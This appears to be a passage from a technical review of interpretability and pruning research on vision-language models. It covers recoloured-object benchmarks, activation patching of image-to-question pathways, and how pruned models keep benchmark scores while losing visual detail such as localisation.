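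Asking for the colour instead of a yes or no makes this shortcut much harder, because signs of editing don't reveal whether the banana is now blue or green. Researchers can also edit some images without changing the answer, and edit in both directions, so that some bananas go from green to yellow. Another option is to avoid editing. For 515 of the 687 pairs in VisualFLIP, a program drew each image from its own description of the scene, so neither image is an altered copy of the other. The photographs in VQA v2 aren't edited either, though the two in a pair can differ in many ways besides the answer.

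A second objection is that blue bananas are rare, so accuracy on PriVE-Bench is a poor forecast of accuracy in normal use. That is true, but the benchmark's images are meant to separate explanations that predict the same answer on ordinary photographs. A changed image can also show something ordinary, such as a red mug recolored green.

The objection is harder to answer if models process strange images differently. Fang and colleagues note that studies with contradictory images rely on an unverified assumption, that what a model has learned also applies to such images. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) provide some evidence for this assumption in *Believing Is Seeing*. They found that eleven open models used the same internal pathway whether or not the image conflicted with the prior.

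Finally, a model that fails on contradictory images may still use ordinary ones. A model that calls a green banana "yellow" may have a strong prior for bananas and still read the colour of a mug correctly. It may even read the colour of yellow bananas, since the prior and the photograph then agree. Consistent success on pairs therefore shows that the answer depends on the image, but failure doesn't show that the model ignores images, because it has several possible causes, including weak visual perception, a strong prior and a confusing edit.

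The most informative pairs for testing a pruned model are those where the full model answers correctly for both images in repeated runs, because the full model clearly uses the image there. If the pruned model gives the same answer for both images in many of these pairs, pruning has removed or weakened something the full model needed to tell them apart, even if the pruned model's accuracy on the original benchmark hasn't changed.

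## Cutting and patching the retained pathway

A pruned model that reliably answers "yellow" for yellow bananas and "green" for green ones must be getting the colour from the image. Changing the photograph doesn't show which surviving edges carry the colour, because it changes the input to all of them. To show that the colour travels along the edges from the image tokens to the question tokens, a researcher has to intervene on those edges and keep the rest of the run the same.

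### Three tests of different strength

The simplest intervention is to block the edges and count how many answers change. If many do, the edges carried something that affected the answers, but not necessarily the colour. Suppose a model refuses to answer when it detects no image, but takes "yellow" from its language prior when it detects one. Cutting the route that signals the presence of an image would turn "yellow" into a refusal. In another model, the route might carry the colour, but cutting it might change nothing because the prior also gives "yellow".

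An image swap gives the full model and the circuit the same new photograph and compares how their answers change. This is a stronger test than a cut because the circuit's answer has to change in the same way as the full model's. A circuit that receives only a signal that some image is present can't match the full model's change from "yellow" to "green". But a swap tests the whole circuit, not a particular pathway.

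Activation patching can show what a pathway carries. The researcher runs the model on an image of a yellow banana and replaces only that pathway's activations with those from a run on a donor image, such as a green banana. If the answer becomes "green", the copied activations carried the colour. If it becomes "blue" or a refusal, the patch has disturbed the model without transferring the donor's content.

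A patching study has to record which answers gain probability. Shijo and colleagues patched in single attention heads from a run on another image and scored each patch by the KL divergence it caused, which measures only how far the answer distribution moves. Suppose the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.90 and "green" and "blue" 0.05 each, and the other image contains nothing blue. A patch that swaps the probabilities of "yellow" and "green" causes a divergence of about 2.46, and so does one that swaps "yellow" and "blue".

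A restoration score does have a direction. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* uses one based on the margin $m$, the score (logit) of one answer minus that of another:

$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{original}}}{m_{\text{donor}} - m_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose the margin of "yellow" over "green" is +4 for the yellow banana and −3 for the green one. A patch that lowers the margin from +4 to −1 scores 5/7, or 0.71, and "green" now outranks "yellow". A patch that only erased the colour, leaving the model to rely on its prior, might lower the margin to +2. It would score 0.29 without transferring any information about green. A partial score is therefore weaker evidence than an answer that changes to the donor's.

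The donor's answer should also be one that the model wouldn't give by default. Suppose a researcher patches from a run on a yellow banana into a run on a green one, and the answer changes to "yellow". The patch may have transferred the donor's colour, or it may have destroyed the evidence for green, so that the model gave its default answer.

### Cutting the routes in a circuit and in the full model

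Shijo and colleagues extracted circuits by mask learning, then made the same cuts in the circuits and in the full models. For each circuit and each full model, they counted the decisions that the cut changed. The table gives the percentage of decisions changed for Qwen3-VL-8B and its circuits at $\varepsilon = 0.25$, with the full model first and the circuit second. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0. The middle layers are 9 to 18 and the late layers are 19 to 27.

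| Edges cut | GQA | POPE | MME | AI2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image to question, middle layers | 27 / 32 | 26 / 48 | 24 / 30 | 23 / 26 |
| Image to question, layers 0 to 27 | 33 / 35 | 25 / 53 | 33 / 37 | 31 / 31 |
| Question to answer position, late layers | 15 / 40 | 7 / 48 | 7 / 41 | 33 / 72 |
| Image to answer position, all layers | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Both the full model and the circuit depend on the route through the question tokens, and neither loses much without the direct route. In Qwen3-VL-2B, too, cutting the direct route never changed more than 3% of decisions.

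The full model and the circuit differ most in the third row. On POPE, cutting the late edges from the question to the answer position changed 7% of the full model's decisions and 48% of the circuit's. Half the correct answers on POPE are "yes", so a circuit that gave the same answer to every question after the cut would change about half its decisions. The cut may have reduced the circuit to something like this, while the full model could still get most of the information to the answer position by other routes. Shijo and colleagues suggest that pruning removed these routes. The effect of cutting an edge in a circuit can therefore greatly exaggerate how much the full model depends on that edge.

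A cut can also affect only the full model. Replacing all updates at the fixed instruction tokens with their means changed 9–19% of the full Qwen3-VL-8B's decisions but none of the circuits' decisions, because the circuits already used those means. The circuits therefore lack some computation at these positions that affects the full model's decisions.

On GQA, two thirds of the full model's answers stayed the same when the question tokens could not read the image in layers 0 to 27. The text may have been enough for some of these questions, and the model may have given the same answer by luck on others. Some image information may also have gone directly to the answer position. Cutting this direct route changed only 1% of answers, but the route through the question tokens was still open. A researcher would have to cut both routes at once to find out whether one backs up the other.

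### Why agreement on ordinary images was not enough

During extraction, Shijo and colleagues change the image tokens in one of three ways, chosen at random. They replace all the tokens with those of another image, replace a random share of them, or replace them with an average token. The fidelity loss adds the divergence on these changed inputs to the divergence on ordinary ones:

$$F(m) = D_{\text{ordinary}}(m) + D_{\text{changed}}(m)$$

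The tolerance $\varepsilon$ applies only to the first term. The next table shows how removing the second term or doubling the number of training questions from 3,000 to 6,000 affected Qwen3-VL-8B's results on GQA.

| Training | Computation kept | KL, ordinary images | KL, swapped images |
|---|---|---|---|
| With changed images | 16.9% | 0.212 | 0.354 |
| With changed images, double data | 16.0% | 0.210 | 0.290 |
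| Ordinary images only | 16.7% | 0.256 | 0.558 |
| Ordinary images only, double data | 16.3% | 0.243 | 0.512 |

The four circuits are almost the same size, so size doesn't explain the differences. Leaving out the changed images raised the divergence by 0.044 on ordinary images and by 0.204 on swapped images. Doubling the number of ordinary questions reversed less than a quarter of the increase on swapped images.

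Ordinary questions are poor at revealing such errors because the text and the image usually favour the same answer. Take the question "Is the banana yellow?", and let $t$ be the evidence for "yes" from the text and $v$ the evidence from the photograph, both in log-odds. Suppose the full model adds them, while one circuit counts the text twice and another relies mostly on the text:

| | Log-odds of "yes" | Ordinary image ($t=1$, $v=1$) | Contrary image ($t=1$, $v=-1$) | KL, contrary image |
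|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | $t + v$ | 0.88 | 0.50 | |
| Circuit without the image | $2t$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Circuit that uses the image too little | $1.5t + 0.5v$ | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

On the ordinary image, the full model and both circuits give "yes" a probability of 0.88, so both circuits have a divergence of zero. More questions of the same kind would not reveal a difference between them. Real benchmarks contain some questions where the text and the image disagree, which may be why doubling the data helped a little. When training includes changed images, every new question also adds new conflicts between text and image, and doubling the data lowered the post-swap divergence from 0.354 to 0.290.

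The cuts support this explanation. Blocking the question tokens' access to the image raised the divergence by 0.97 in the full model, 0.61 in the circuit trained with changed images and 0.47 in the circuit trained without them. To check whether the difference between the circuits came from the updates each had kept at the image positions, Shijo and colleagues restored all those updates and repeated the cut. The divergence then rose by 0.67 in the circuit trained with changed images and 0.52 in the other.

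They caution that these numbers measure the size of the disturbance, not whether the circuit and the full model react to the cut in the same way. The swap results are also limited because they come from 200 pairs of images, and because swaps are one of the changes used in training, so the circuit trained with changed images had practice at this kind of test. When a random swap produces a question that doesn't fit the image, the circuit also has to match how the full model handles the mismatch.

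### Patching from one banana to another

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) report the closest published experiment to the banana example in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*. They ran each model on recoloured objects from *Pixels Versus Priors*, such as a blue banana, and replaced the model's hidden states at a single layer with those from a run on the yellow banana. They tested nine models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 images per model.

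Replacing the states at every position changed 60–84% of answers from the colour in the image to the usual colour. This result is weak evidence about the mechanism because the question is the same in both runs, so the later layers receive exactly what they received in the donor run and should produce the donor's answer however the model works.

Patching the image tokens alone moved 51–84% of answers, while patching the text tokens alone moved at most 2%. At that layer, the information that decides the colour was still mostly at the image positions.

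In Qwen2-VL-7B, patching the image tokens changed 57% of answers, patching the text tokens changed none, and patching everything changed 82%. So in about a quarter of cases, changing the answer required patching more than the image tokens. Some of the evidence for blue had probably already reached the text positions, where it could preserve the answer "blue" after the image tokens were patched. A researcher who patched only the text tokens would have concluded that they held none of this evidence.

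The donor's colour, yellow, is also the default answer here, so the patch may only have destroyed the evidence for blue. Patching from the blue banana into a run on the yellow one would test this, because the prior couldn't explain a change to "blue".

Other objects avoid this problem because they have no usual colour. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025), in *V-SEAM*, edited only the region of a photograph that mattered to the question, for example by changing a red object to green. They then copied activations from the run on the original into the run on the edited version and measured how far the score of the original answer rose. In LLaVA-1.5-7B and InstructBLIP-7B, information about which objects were present mattered most in roughly layers 5 to 10, and information about attributes and relations in layers 9 to 15. Their measure has the right direction, but the score for "red" can rise without the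 model's answer changing to "red". They also kept only questions the model answered correctly for the original image and wrongly for the edited one, so the results don't show how often patching would work on questions in general.

### Where the image's evidence reaches the answer

Vankadaru and DuTell traced image evidence through eleven open models with eight architectures. Most of their results come from images that defy expectation, such as a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder instead of a parrot. They kept an image for a given model only if the model favoured the expected answer without the image. They then measured the margin by which the model favoured the answer the image supports over the expected one.

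They ran each model on the original image and replaced some of its activations with those from a grayscale version, which weakens the evidence for the unexpected object. They did this in eight bands of layers, at either the image positions or the answer position. In the early bands, patching the image positions reproduced the full effect of the grayscale image, and patching the answer position had no effect. In the late bands, the reverse was mostly true. Some shift like this is inevitable because the evidence starts at the image positions and has to reach the answer position. The finding is the depth of the shift, which ranged from 53% of the way through the network in Llama-3.2-11B to 74% in Fuyu-8B.

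This probably explains a result that seems to conflict with other patching studies. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched only the last token, at most 1% of answers moved to the prior, and they concluded that this standard method fails for vision-language models. But they chose the layer based on where the image-supported answer first outscores the prior's, which averaged 42% of depth in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Vankadaru and DuTell put the crossing in that model at 58%. The patch would then come before the evidence had reached the last token.

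The crossing came at 57% of depth in LLaVA-NeXT and at 73% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* reports a similar difference for images that contradict a written statement. A LLaVA model's answer settled in the middle of the network, while Qwen2.5-VL's preference flipped sharply in the late layers.

The crossing shows when the evidence reaches the answer position but not the route it took. To study the route, Vankadaru and DuTell used a donor image of the same scene that matched the prior. The share of the effect that passed through the question tokens ranged from almost none in Fuyu to more than half in Gemma-3-12B, and the crossing depth changed with the donor. Fuyu's result may reflect its unusual design, since it has no vision encoder and passes image patches directly to the language model. Still, the route from image to question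 to answer recurs in the pruned circuits but may not hold for every vision-language model.

### Heads for the image and heads for the prior

Vankadaru and DuTell also looked for the attention heads that write the image's evidence into the answer. They used the method from Ortu, Jin and colleagues' *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* to choose the 20 heads at the answer position that contributed most directly to the image-supported answer. They chose the heads using half of the images and tested them on the rest. As a control, they removed randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

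In ten of the eleven models, replacing the outputs of the 20 heads with their means reversed 4–25% of the decisions that had followed the image, while no random set of heads reversed more than 6.5%. The margin over random heads was large in Emu3 (25.2% against 0.7–6.5%) and small in Idefics2 (4.1% against 0–2.4%). In Gemma-3-12B, the eleventh model, the 20 heads reversed only 1.8%, though heads selected by the estimated effect of removing them reversed more decisions than random heads did.

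Strengthening the heads worked less reliably than removing them. Tripling each head's deviation from its mean made the answer follow the image in 12–33% of the cases where the prior had overridden it. This worked better than strengthening random sets of heads in eight of nine models. On a second dataset, it did so in only five of nine, and it also lost too many answers that had correctly followed the image. So the prior can override a pathway that carries the right evidence, and strengthening the signal corrects only a minority of these cases.

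*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* concludes that the five models it tested follow the image by default and need a small set of heads to answer from memory. The researchers asked each model what colour an object such as a blue strawberry was "here" or "usually". The image was the same in both runs, so patching between them identified the heads that determine whether the model answers from the image or from memory. These were only 2.5–4.8% of the heads, mostly in the second half of the network. When the researchers zeroed the heads that promote answering from memory, 68–96% of the "usually" answers changed from the usual colour to the colour in the image, but only 0.8–7.5% of the "here" answers changed.

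Removing heads made the model follow the prior in Vankadaru and DuTell's study, but here it makes the model follow the image. Both findings can be right because the studies removed different heads. The strawberry question explicitly asks for general knowledge, and the heads help the model use it, whereas in the pirate experiment the model should follow the image and the prior interferes. The two studies also selected different cases. The strawberry results count only the images for which the model answered both questions correctly, between 73 and 212 of 467.

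A further test in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* suggests that the asymmetry depends partly on how the researchers searched for heads. They repeated the search with the question fixed and the image changed, which should find heads that respond to the colour in the image. The table shows the share of answers that changed when they removed the heads from each search.

| Model | "Usually" heads: "usually" / "here" answers | Image heads: "usually" / "here" answers |
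|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 84.9% / 1.4% | 1.4% / 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 68.4% / 2.4% | 0.5% / 9.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 75.0% / 7.5% | 3.8% / 32.1% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 95.9% / 0.8% | 35.7% / 17.4% |
| PaliGemma 10B | 88.7% / 1.7% | 25.7% / 1.8% |

The paper points out that the largest effect on the "here" answers, 40.6%, is well below the 68–96% in the main search, and takes this as evidence that vision is the default. But in three of the five models, the second search found heads that matter much more for answers from the image than for answers from memory, so visual answers in these models do depend on particular heads, though less heavily. The researchers suggest pairing each question with each image to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the conflict.

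Extracting a circuit using only questions about what is in the photograph may discard the heads that supply general knowledge, which could make the circuit better than the full model at reporting that a pictured banana is green. If the extraction removes heads that write the image's evidence, the circuit will answer from the prior more often than the full model does.

### The same question about a picture and a list of words

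Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, give a reason for caution about inferring that a pruned circuit uses heads at the question tokens to process images just because it keeps many of them. They gave three models five tasks, each in a picture version and a text version. For example, a model had to count the bananas in a picture or count how often "banana" appears in a list of words.

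For each version, they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They replaced activations outside the circuit with those from a prompt for which the wrong answer would have been correct.

The circuits for pictures and for text had few parts in common. After subtracting the overlap expected by chance, they shared 12% of their parts at the question tokens, 38% at the answer position and almost none at the positions that held the picture or the list. The researchers then swapped parts between the two circuits. Swapping the parts at the question tokens or the answer position had little effect, but swapping those that processed the picture or the list lowered performance to the level of randomly chosen parts.

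Different attention heads at the question tokens can perform much the same function, and that function isn't specific to images. The fact that these heads survive pruning therefore doesn't by itself show that a circuit is visual. Better evidence comes from identifying what information they take from the image positions and testing whether changing it changes the answer.

Nikankin and colleagues find essential processing at the image positions, whereas Shijo and colleagues' circuit for Qwen3-VL-2B on GQA keeps no attention updates there. The tasks may explain part of this difference. Counting and spatial order require the model to relate several objects, and Shijo and colleagues' circuits for AI2D diagrams did keep heads at the image positions. The methods also differ. Nikankin and colleagues rank parts by their estimated effect in the full model, where a part can matter even if a smaller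 circuit can manage without it.

Nikankin and colleagues also copied the image tokens' hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones in a second run on the same image. This raised accuracy on the picture versions by 4.6 points on average and closed about a third of the gap to the text versions. In later layers the image tokens had become more like the corresponding words, but by then the model had already passed their information to the question tokens. A circuit's surviving edges may therefore carry the right content in a form that later layers can't fully use.

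### Backup routes and unnatural activations

As with edges, removing a head can appear to have little effect because other components compensate for it. In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, removing a group of 21 heads from Qwen2.5-VL 7B changed many answers, but for 85.5% of those answers, removing any one of the heads alone changed nothing. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect. The amount of backup therefore differs widely between these two models.

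Replacement values, including the zeros used in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, can themselves cause damage. Wang and colleagues saw a similar risk in adding strong noise, so they edited only the relevant region of each image. They still discarded about 10% of their edits because the change had failed or had spread to other parts of the image.

Removing random directions as a control can reveal whether an intervention has damaged the model in general. Vankadaru and DuTell removed 256 chosen directions from the hidden states at the image positions in three LLaVA models. This reversed 34–42% of the decisions that had followed the image but only 3–5% of those that had followed the prior, and removing random directions changed almost nothing. In Gemma-3, however, removing random directions reversed more of the image-based decisions than removing the chosen ones did. Without the control, the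 researchers might have attributed the effect of disturbing Gemma-3 to the chosen directions.

Activations copied from the full model into a pruned circuit may not fit with the fixed means around them. A researcher can avoid this mismatch by running the pruned circuit on the donor image and copying the activations from that run.

Preprocessing can also weaken an intervention before it reaches the model. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks each photograph to 336 pixels across, which removes much of any blur or noise added at full size. When Vankadaru and DuTell degraded the full-size images, the estimated weight of image clarity in the decision was close to zero in LLaVA-1.5 and two other models with fixed input sizes (0.06, 0.07 and −0.01). When they applied the same degradation after resizing, the weights rose to 0.31, 0.31 and 0.33. A researcher who blurred the original photographs might have wrongly concluded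 that these models hardly used the image.

### Routes that only signal that an image is present

The opposite mistake is to confuse a signal that an image is present with information about what the image shows. Cutting the pathway or substituting average image tokens is most prone to this mistake because either can remove the presence signal along with the content. With a donor photograph, both runs include an image, so if the answer changes to the donor's, the presence signal can't be the reason.

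Two results from Vankadaru and DuTell help rule out this explanation. In the three LLaVA models, nearly all the decisions that had followed the image changed when they replaced it with a blank grey one. In ten of the eleven models, turning only the unexpected object grey lowered the margin more than turning the rest of the image grey, and greying an area of the same size elsewhere hardly changed the margin. The model received an image each time, so the effect came from the object.

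The findings from unusual images are less well supported for ordinary photographs. When the researchers tested the LLaVA models on pairs of photographs with opposite yes/no answers, the object no longer mattered more than the rest of the picture. This may be partly because many of the questions concern more than one object.

A researcher could test whether a pruned circuit's retained edges carry colour from the image by using photographs of mugs, which have no usual colour. The circuit runs on a red mug, but the question tokens receive the image tokens' keys and values from its run on a green mug. All other positions still receive the keys and values from the red mug. If the answer becomes "green", and the reverse patch gives "red", the retained edges carry the colour. A patch from another photograph of a red mug should leave the answer at "red". If it changes the answer, the patching itself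 is disturbing the circuit. The same patches in the full model would show whether it uses these edges too, though if its answer stayed at "red", a backup route might be supplying the original colour.

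## What pruned models lose while their scores hold

Activation patching can show what information a pruned model's remaining edges carry, but most pruning studies report only scores. Some of these studies also include a task that the same pruned model fails, which reveals losses that its good scores on other tasks don't reflect.

The studies prune in three ways. Removing image tokens discards part of the image but leaves every weight in place. Masking attention paths keeps all the tokens but limits which positions can attend to which others. Deleting weights can change the computation at every position. Masking is the closest of the three to cutting edges in a circuit, but researchers often retrain the model after masking, whereas the circuits of Shijo and colleagues keep the original weights. A result about one kind of pruning therefore doesn't necessarily apply to another kind, or to a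 circuit.

### No image, or only a coarse one

A pruned model may keep its score because the questions need no image, or because they need only a coarse one. "What colour is the banana?" may need no image. "Is there a banana on the table?" usually needs one, but a thumbnail would be enough. "Draw a box around the banana on the left" requires the banana's exact position.

A pruned model can keep its score on questions that need no image even if its remaining cross-modal pathway carries no visual information. If the questions need only a coarse view of the image, the pathway must still carry some information, but the score doesn't show whether that includes positions, small print or exact shades. Running the model without the image can distinguish these two cases. Testing whether the detail has survived requires a task that depends on it.

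### Image tokens

In *Feather the Throttle*, Endo, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) studied FastV, which ranks image tokens by the attention they receive from the last text token and drops the lowest-ranked ones after an early layer. They dropped 75% of the image tokens after the third layer of a model built on Llama 2 7B. The table gives the fall in score as a percentage of the unpruned model's score.

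| Benchmark | What it tests | Fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VSR | spatial relations, true or false | 0.1 |
| AI2D | diagrams | 3.5 |
| TallyQA | counting | 3.7 |
| POPE | whether an object is present | 4.8 |
| VizWiz | photographs taken by users | 5.1 |
| GQA | objects and their relations | 7.7 |
| VQAv2 | general questions | 7.9 |
| TextVQA | text in photographs | 42.0 |
| RefCOCO and three similar sets | locating a described object | 86.0–91.0 |

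On RefCOCO, where the model draws a box around the object a phrase describes, the score fell from about 60% to 6.7%.

FastV discarded most of the top of each picture. The tokens it kept were on average 80.7% of the way down. Endo and colleagues attribute this to the language model's position encoding, which weakens attention between distant positions. The model receives image tokens row by row from the top, so the bottom rows are closest to the text and rank highest.

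They considered two explanations for the good scores on the other tasks. Information from the top of the picture might have moved into later image tokens during the first three layers, before FastV removed the tokens it came from. Or the bottom of the picture might be enough to answer most of the questions. To test this, they recorded which tokens FastV kept and reran the model with only those tokens entering the language model. The discarded tokens could no longer pass information to the others there, yet scores fell little or not at all. They concluded that many benchmarks don't require detailed visual understanding.

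This test doesn't cover the vision encoder, which mixes information across the whole picture before passing it to the language model, so a token from the bottom row may still carry information about the top. Ruling this out would require greying out the top of the photograph itself. But any such information was too coarse for drawing boxes.

Endo and colleagues also ran the model without any image tokens. Scores dropped substantially on most of the benchmarks, including POPE, GQA and TallyQA, so on those three the model needs part of the image but not all of it. The exceptions were VizWiz and AI2D, where its score may hardly depend on the image.

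The AI2D result may be due more to this model than to the questions. When Shijo and colleagues cut the question tokens' access to the image in Qwen3-VL-8B, 31% of its decisions on AI2D changed. The model that Endo and colleagues used got only about 54% of AI2D right to begin with, so it may have been poor at reading diagrams. The small drop on VSR is also weak evidence, because the full model judged only about 63% of the true-or-false statements correctly, which is not far above guessing.

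Scores on most of these benchmarks also depend little on which tokens are kept. When Endo and colleagues kept an evenly spaced quarter of the tokens instead of those FastV selects, the average localisation score rose from 5.9% to 28.0%, but AI2D rose only from 52.4% to 53.0% and POPE from 83.2% to 85.2%. In *Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wen, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 95.0% of its average score on eight benchmarks with a random quarter of its image tokens, and 89.8% with the quarter FastV selected. It kept 70.8% even with the quarter that had the lowest attention scores. On localisation, none of the five methods they tested kept more than 23.2% of the unpruned model's score after removing 77.8% of the tokens.

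*Stop Looking for Important Tokens in Multimodal Language Models* (2025) also found that models perform comparably with very different sets of surviving tokens, just as many different sets of edges can support the same task in GPT-2. The position of the surviving tokens is therefore poor evidence of which part of the picture an answer came from.

Like FastV, VisionZip, which selects and merges tokens before they enter the language model, preserves performance on general questions better than on localisation. In *MWOP*'s comparisons, it lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's score from 63.1% to 61.8% on GQA and from 77.9% to 8.5% on RefCOCO.

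### Shrinking the picture

In *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four compression methods with shrinking the image before it enters Qwen2-VL-7B, which then produces fewer tokens. Halving the width and height removes 75% of the tokens. Across eight benchmarks, the model kept an average of 91.0% of its full score with the shrunken images, compared with 82.7–84.9% with the four compression methods. Even at a tenth of the original width and height, it scored 43.5% on GQA, compared with 62.3% at full size.

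Shrinking an image blurs fine detail everywhere, so these results suggest that many questions need at most a coarse image. But the four methods did better than shrinking on ChartQA, which asks about charts. With 88.89% of the tokens removed, the score was 24.8% with shrunken images and 30.8–48.4% with the four methods. Charts contain small labels and numbers, and a selective method can keep some of these at full resolution.

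However, the main experiments don't test the model without an image. Some of the questions it still answers from a tiny image may need no image at all, and the results don't separate these from the questions that need the tiny image.

Liao and colleagues suggest judging compression methods on "difficult" questions, which the full model answers correctly but gets wrong when the image is shrunk. At 75% compression, the four methods averaged 50–54% on these questions and 85–87% on those the model still got right with the shrunken image. Liao and colleagues conclude that advanced methods are necessary for questions that really test visual understanding. But shrinking the image scores zero on the difficult questions by definition, so any method that makes different mistakes will beat it. On POPE, where the answers are yes or no, random guessing would get half of the difficult questions right.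 The B-Clean filter has a similar weakness.

### Missed objects on adversarial POPE

POPE's adversarial questions are about objects that are missing from the picture but often appear with the ones it shows. For a photograph of a fruit bowl, the question might be about a banana that isn't there. A model that relies on such associations should answer "yes" too often.

In *Evading Visual Aphasia*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied FastV to LLaVA-1.5, which normally uses 576 image tokens. Accuracy on the adversarial questions fell from 85.13% to 83.40% with 288 tokens, 80.47% with 192 and 76.70% with 128. With 128 tokens, the model kept 90% of its accuracy but only 76% of its margin over chance, since guessing scores 50%.

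Ma and colleagues attribute the drop to "visual aphasia", in which a model that has lost visual evidence relies on its language priors. They report only accuracy for these questions, and no results with the image removed. Accuracy doesn't distinguish a false "yes" from a missed object, and several other results suggest that missed objects are the main problem.

POPE's three versions share the same questions about present objects and differ only in how the absent objects are chosen, according to *ASAP* (2026). *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs* (2026) reports that FastV lowered Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 5.4 points on the adversarial version and 6.2 points on the version with randomly chosen absent objects. If pruning made a model rely more on associations, accuracy should fall most on the adversarial version.

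*MINT* (2025) gives enough figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B to calculate both kinds of error. Let $a$ be the accuracy and $F$ the F1 score, which combines the share of present objects that the model finds with the share of its "yes" answers that are right. Half of POPE's questions are about present objects, so the share of present objects found, $r$, and the share of absent objects wrongly reported, $f$, are

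$$r = \frac{F(1-a)}{1-F}, \qquad f = r + 1 - 2a$$

| Absent objects | Image tokens | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 576 | 77% | 8% |
| Random | 72 | 43% | 4% |
| Adversarial | 576 | 77% | 18% |
| Adversarial | 72 | 46% | 6% |

The pruned model missed many more real objects and mentioned fewer that weren't there. It was pruned with a different method from FastV, but FastV may have a similar effect. In Ma and colleagues' main results, the POPE score rises from 93.78 to 96.62 when FastV keeps 128 tokens. This score is probably precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, which can rise when a model answers "yes" less often. *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning* (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5 to describe the 500 POPE images. With FastV at 128 tokens, the model mentioned 1,693 objects instead of 2,205, and the share that weren't in the picture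 fell from 24.7% to 19.1%.

Misses can outnumber false reports even before pruning. The baseline model in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) missed 327 present objects on the adversarial questions and falsely reported 183 absent ones.

Ma and colleagues may be right that pruning makes the model use the image less, because answering "no" whenever visual evidence is missing is also a habit that doesn't depend on the photograph. But this habit is different from guessing what usually belongs in a scene. Their example is ambiguous too. Asked for the name on a small café sign, the pruned model answered "The Camel Cafe", apparently because a camel dominates the picture. That answer depends on the photograph, though on the wrong part of it. The unpruned model also gave a wrong answer, "Caffe Vivo".

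Pruning can improve results on POPE. The method in *ASAP* cut LLaVA-1.5's image tokens to 128 and raised its F1 score on the adversarial questions from 84.21 to 85.17. The method pools background tokens, which preserves information about which objects are present but can lose text and exact colour. A model pruned this way might correctly report a banana but be unable to tell whether it is yellow or slightly green.

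### Attention paths

*MWOP* kept every token and masked connections inside attention heads. In tests without retraining, removing 30% of the heads in LLaVA-OneVision-7B left 96.1% of the score on general questions but only 49.3% on grounding. Masking the same share of each path separately, so that a head could lose its image-to-text path but keep its text-to-text path, left 99.6% on general questions and 95.3% on grounding. Tests on general questions alone would have shown little difference between the two methods.

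The final version masks 40% of the image-to-image, 60% of the image-to-text and 10% of the text-to-text blocks, where a block is one path in one head. After retraining, it kept 100.0% of the average score of an unmasked model retrained on the same data, measured across 12 benchmarks. Models with random masks of the same size kept 89.4% after the same retraining. These models kept 96.0% on general questions but 81.8% on grounding, so scores on general questions again barely reflected which connections the model had lost.

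With the chosen masks, the retrained model kept 100.3% of its grounding score. This is good evidence that the model still uses the image, even without a test that withholds it, because the words alone don't give an object's position in a particular photograph.

Without retraining, grounding collapsed once the image-to-image mask passed 40%, but the retrained model kept 98.5% of its grounding score with a 60% mask. The retraining used 282,000 examples and LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. This result is much weaker evidence about the original model's pathways, because retraining could have trained the remaining connections to take over the function of the masked ones.

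ShortV, another method in the comparison, skips the updates to image tokens in selected layers. This lowered the RefCOCO score from 77.9% to 46.3%, but retraining brought it back to 76.3%. The original model relied on those updates, although the retrained score alone would suggest they were unnecessary.

### Weights

In an early study of weight pruning, *Compressing and Debiasing Vision-Language Pre-Trained Models for Visual Question Answering* (2023), Si and colleagues tested what the remaining network had learned by using data such as VQA-CP, where the pattern of answers differs between training and test. They searched for sparse subnetworks that also did well on this data and found some that were competitive with a full model trained to rely less on language priors.

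A subnetwork that kept only the training set's answer patterns should do badly on VQA-CP, but Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan showed that scores on that test can improve without better visual grounding. The search for subnetworks also involved training, so the results don't show which pathways an existing model uses.

Huang, Thede and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a pruned model can lose much of what it gains from images while some of its scores hold, in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026). They removed attention heads and feed-forward neurons from the language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B and, before any retraining, tested each pruned version with and without images. The table shows the average score on nine benchmarks, the gain from the image and the score on POPE.

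| Reduction in size | With images | Text only | Gain from images | Share of score kept | Share of gain kept | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.70 | 40.30 | 13.40 | 100% | 100% | 86.99 |
| 15% | 48.80 | 38.87 | 9.93 | 91% | 74% | 86.57 |
| 30% | 42.90 | 36.12 | 6.78 | 80% | 51% | 86.29 |
| 45% | 17.42 | 17.36 | 0.06 | 32% | 0% | 45.96 |

With a 30% reduction, the POPE score fell by less than one point, although the average gain from images halved. GQA fell from 61.98 to 52.59, and DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, fell from 28.10 to 17.90. The pruned model could still detect objects but was much worse at tasks that need more than that.

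The table's text-only score at 15%, 38.87, is uncertain. Huang and colleagues report a fall of 1.07%, which would make the score 39.87 and the share of the gain kept 67% rather than 74%.

They conclude that light pruning mainly damages the alignment between vision and language, because retraining only the projector restored over 95% of the original performance at a 15% reduction. But a pruned model may gain less from images because its reasoning is damaged, even if it receives the same visual information. The retrained projector could also be compensating for damage elsewhere.

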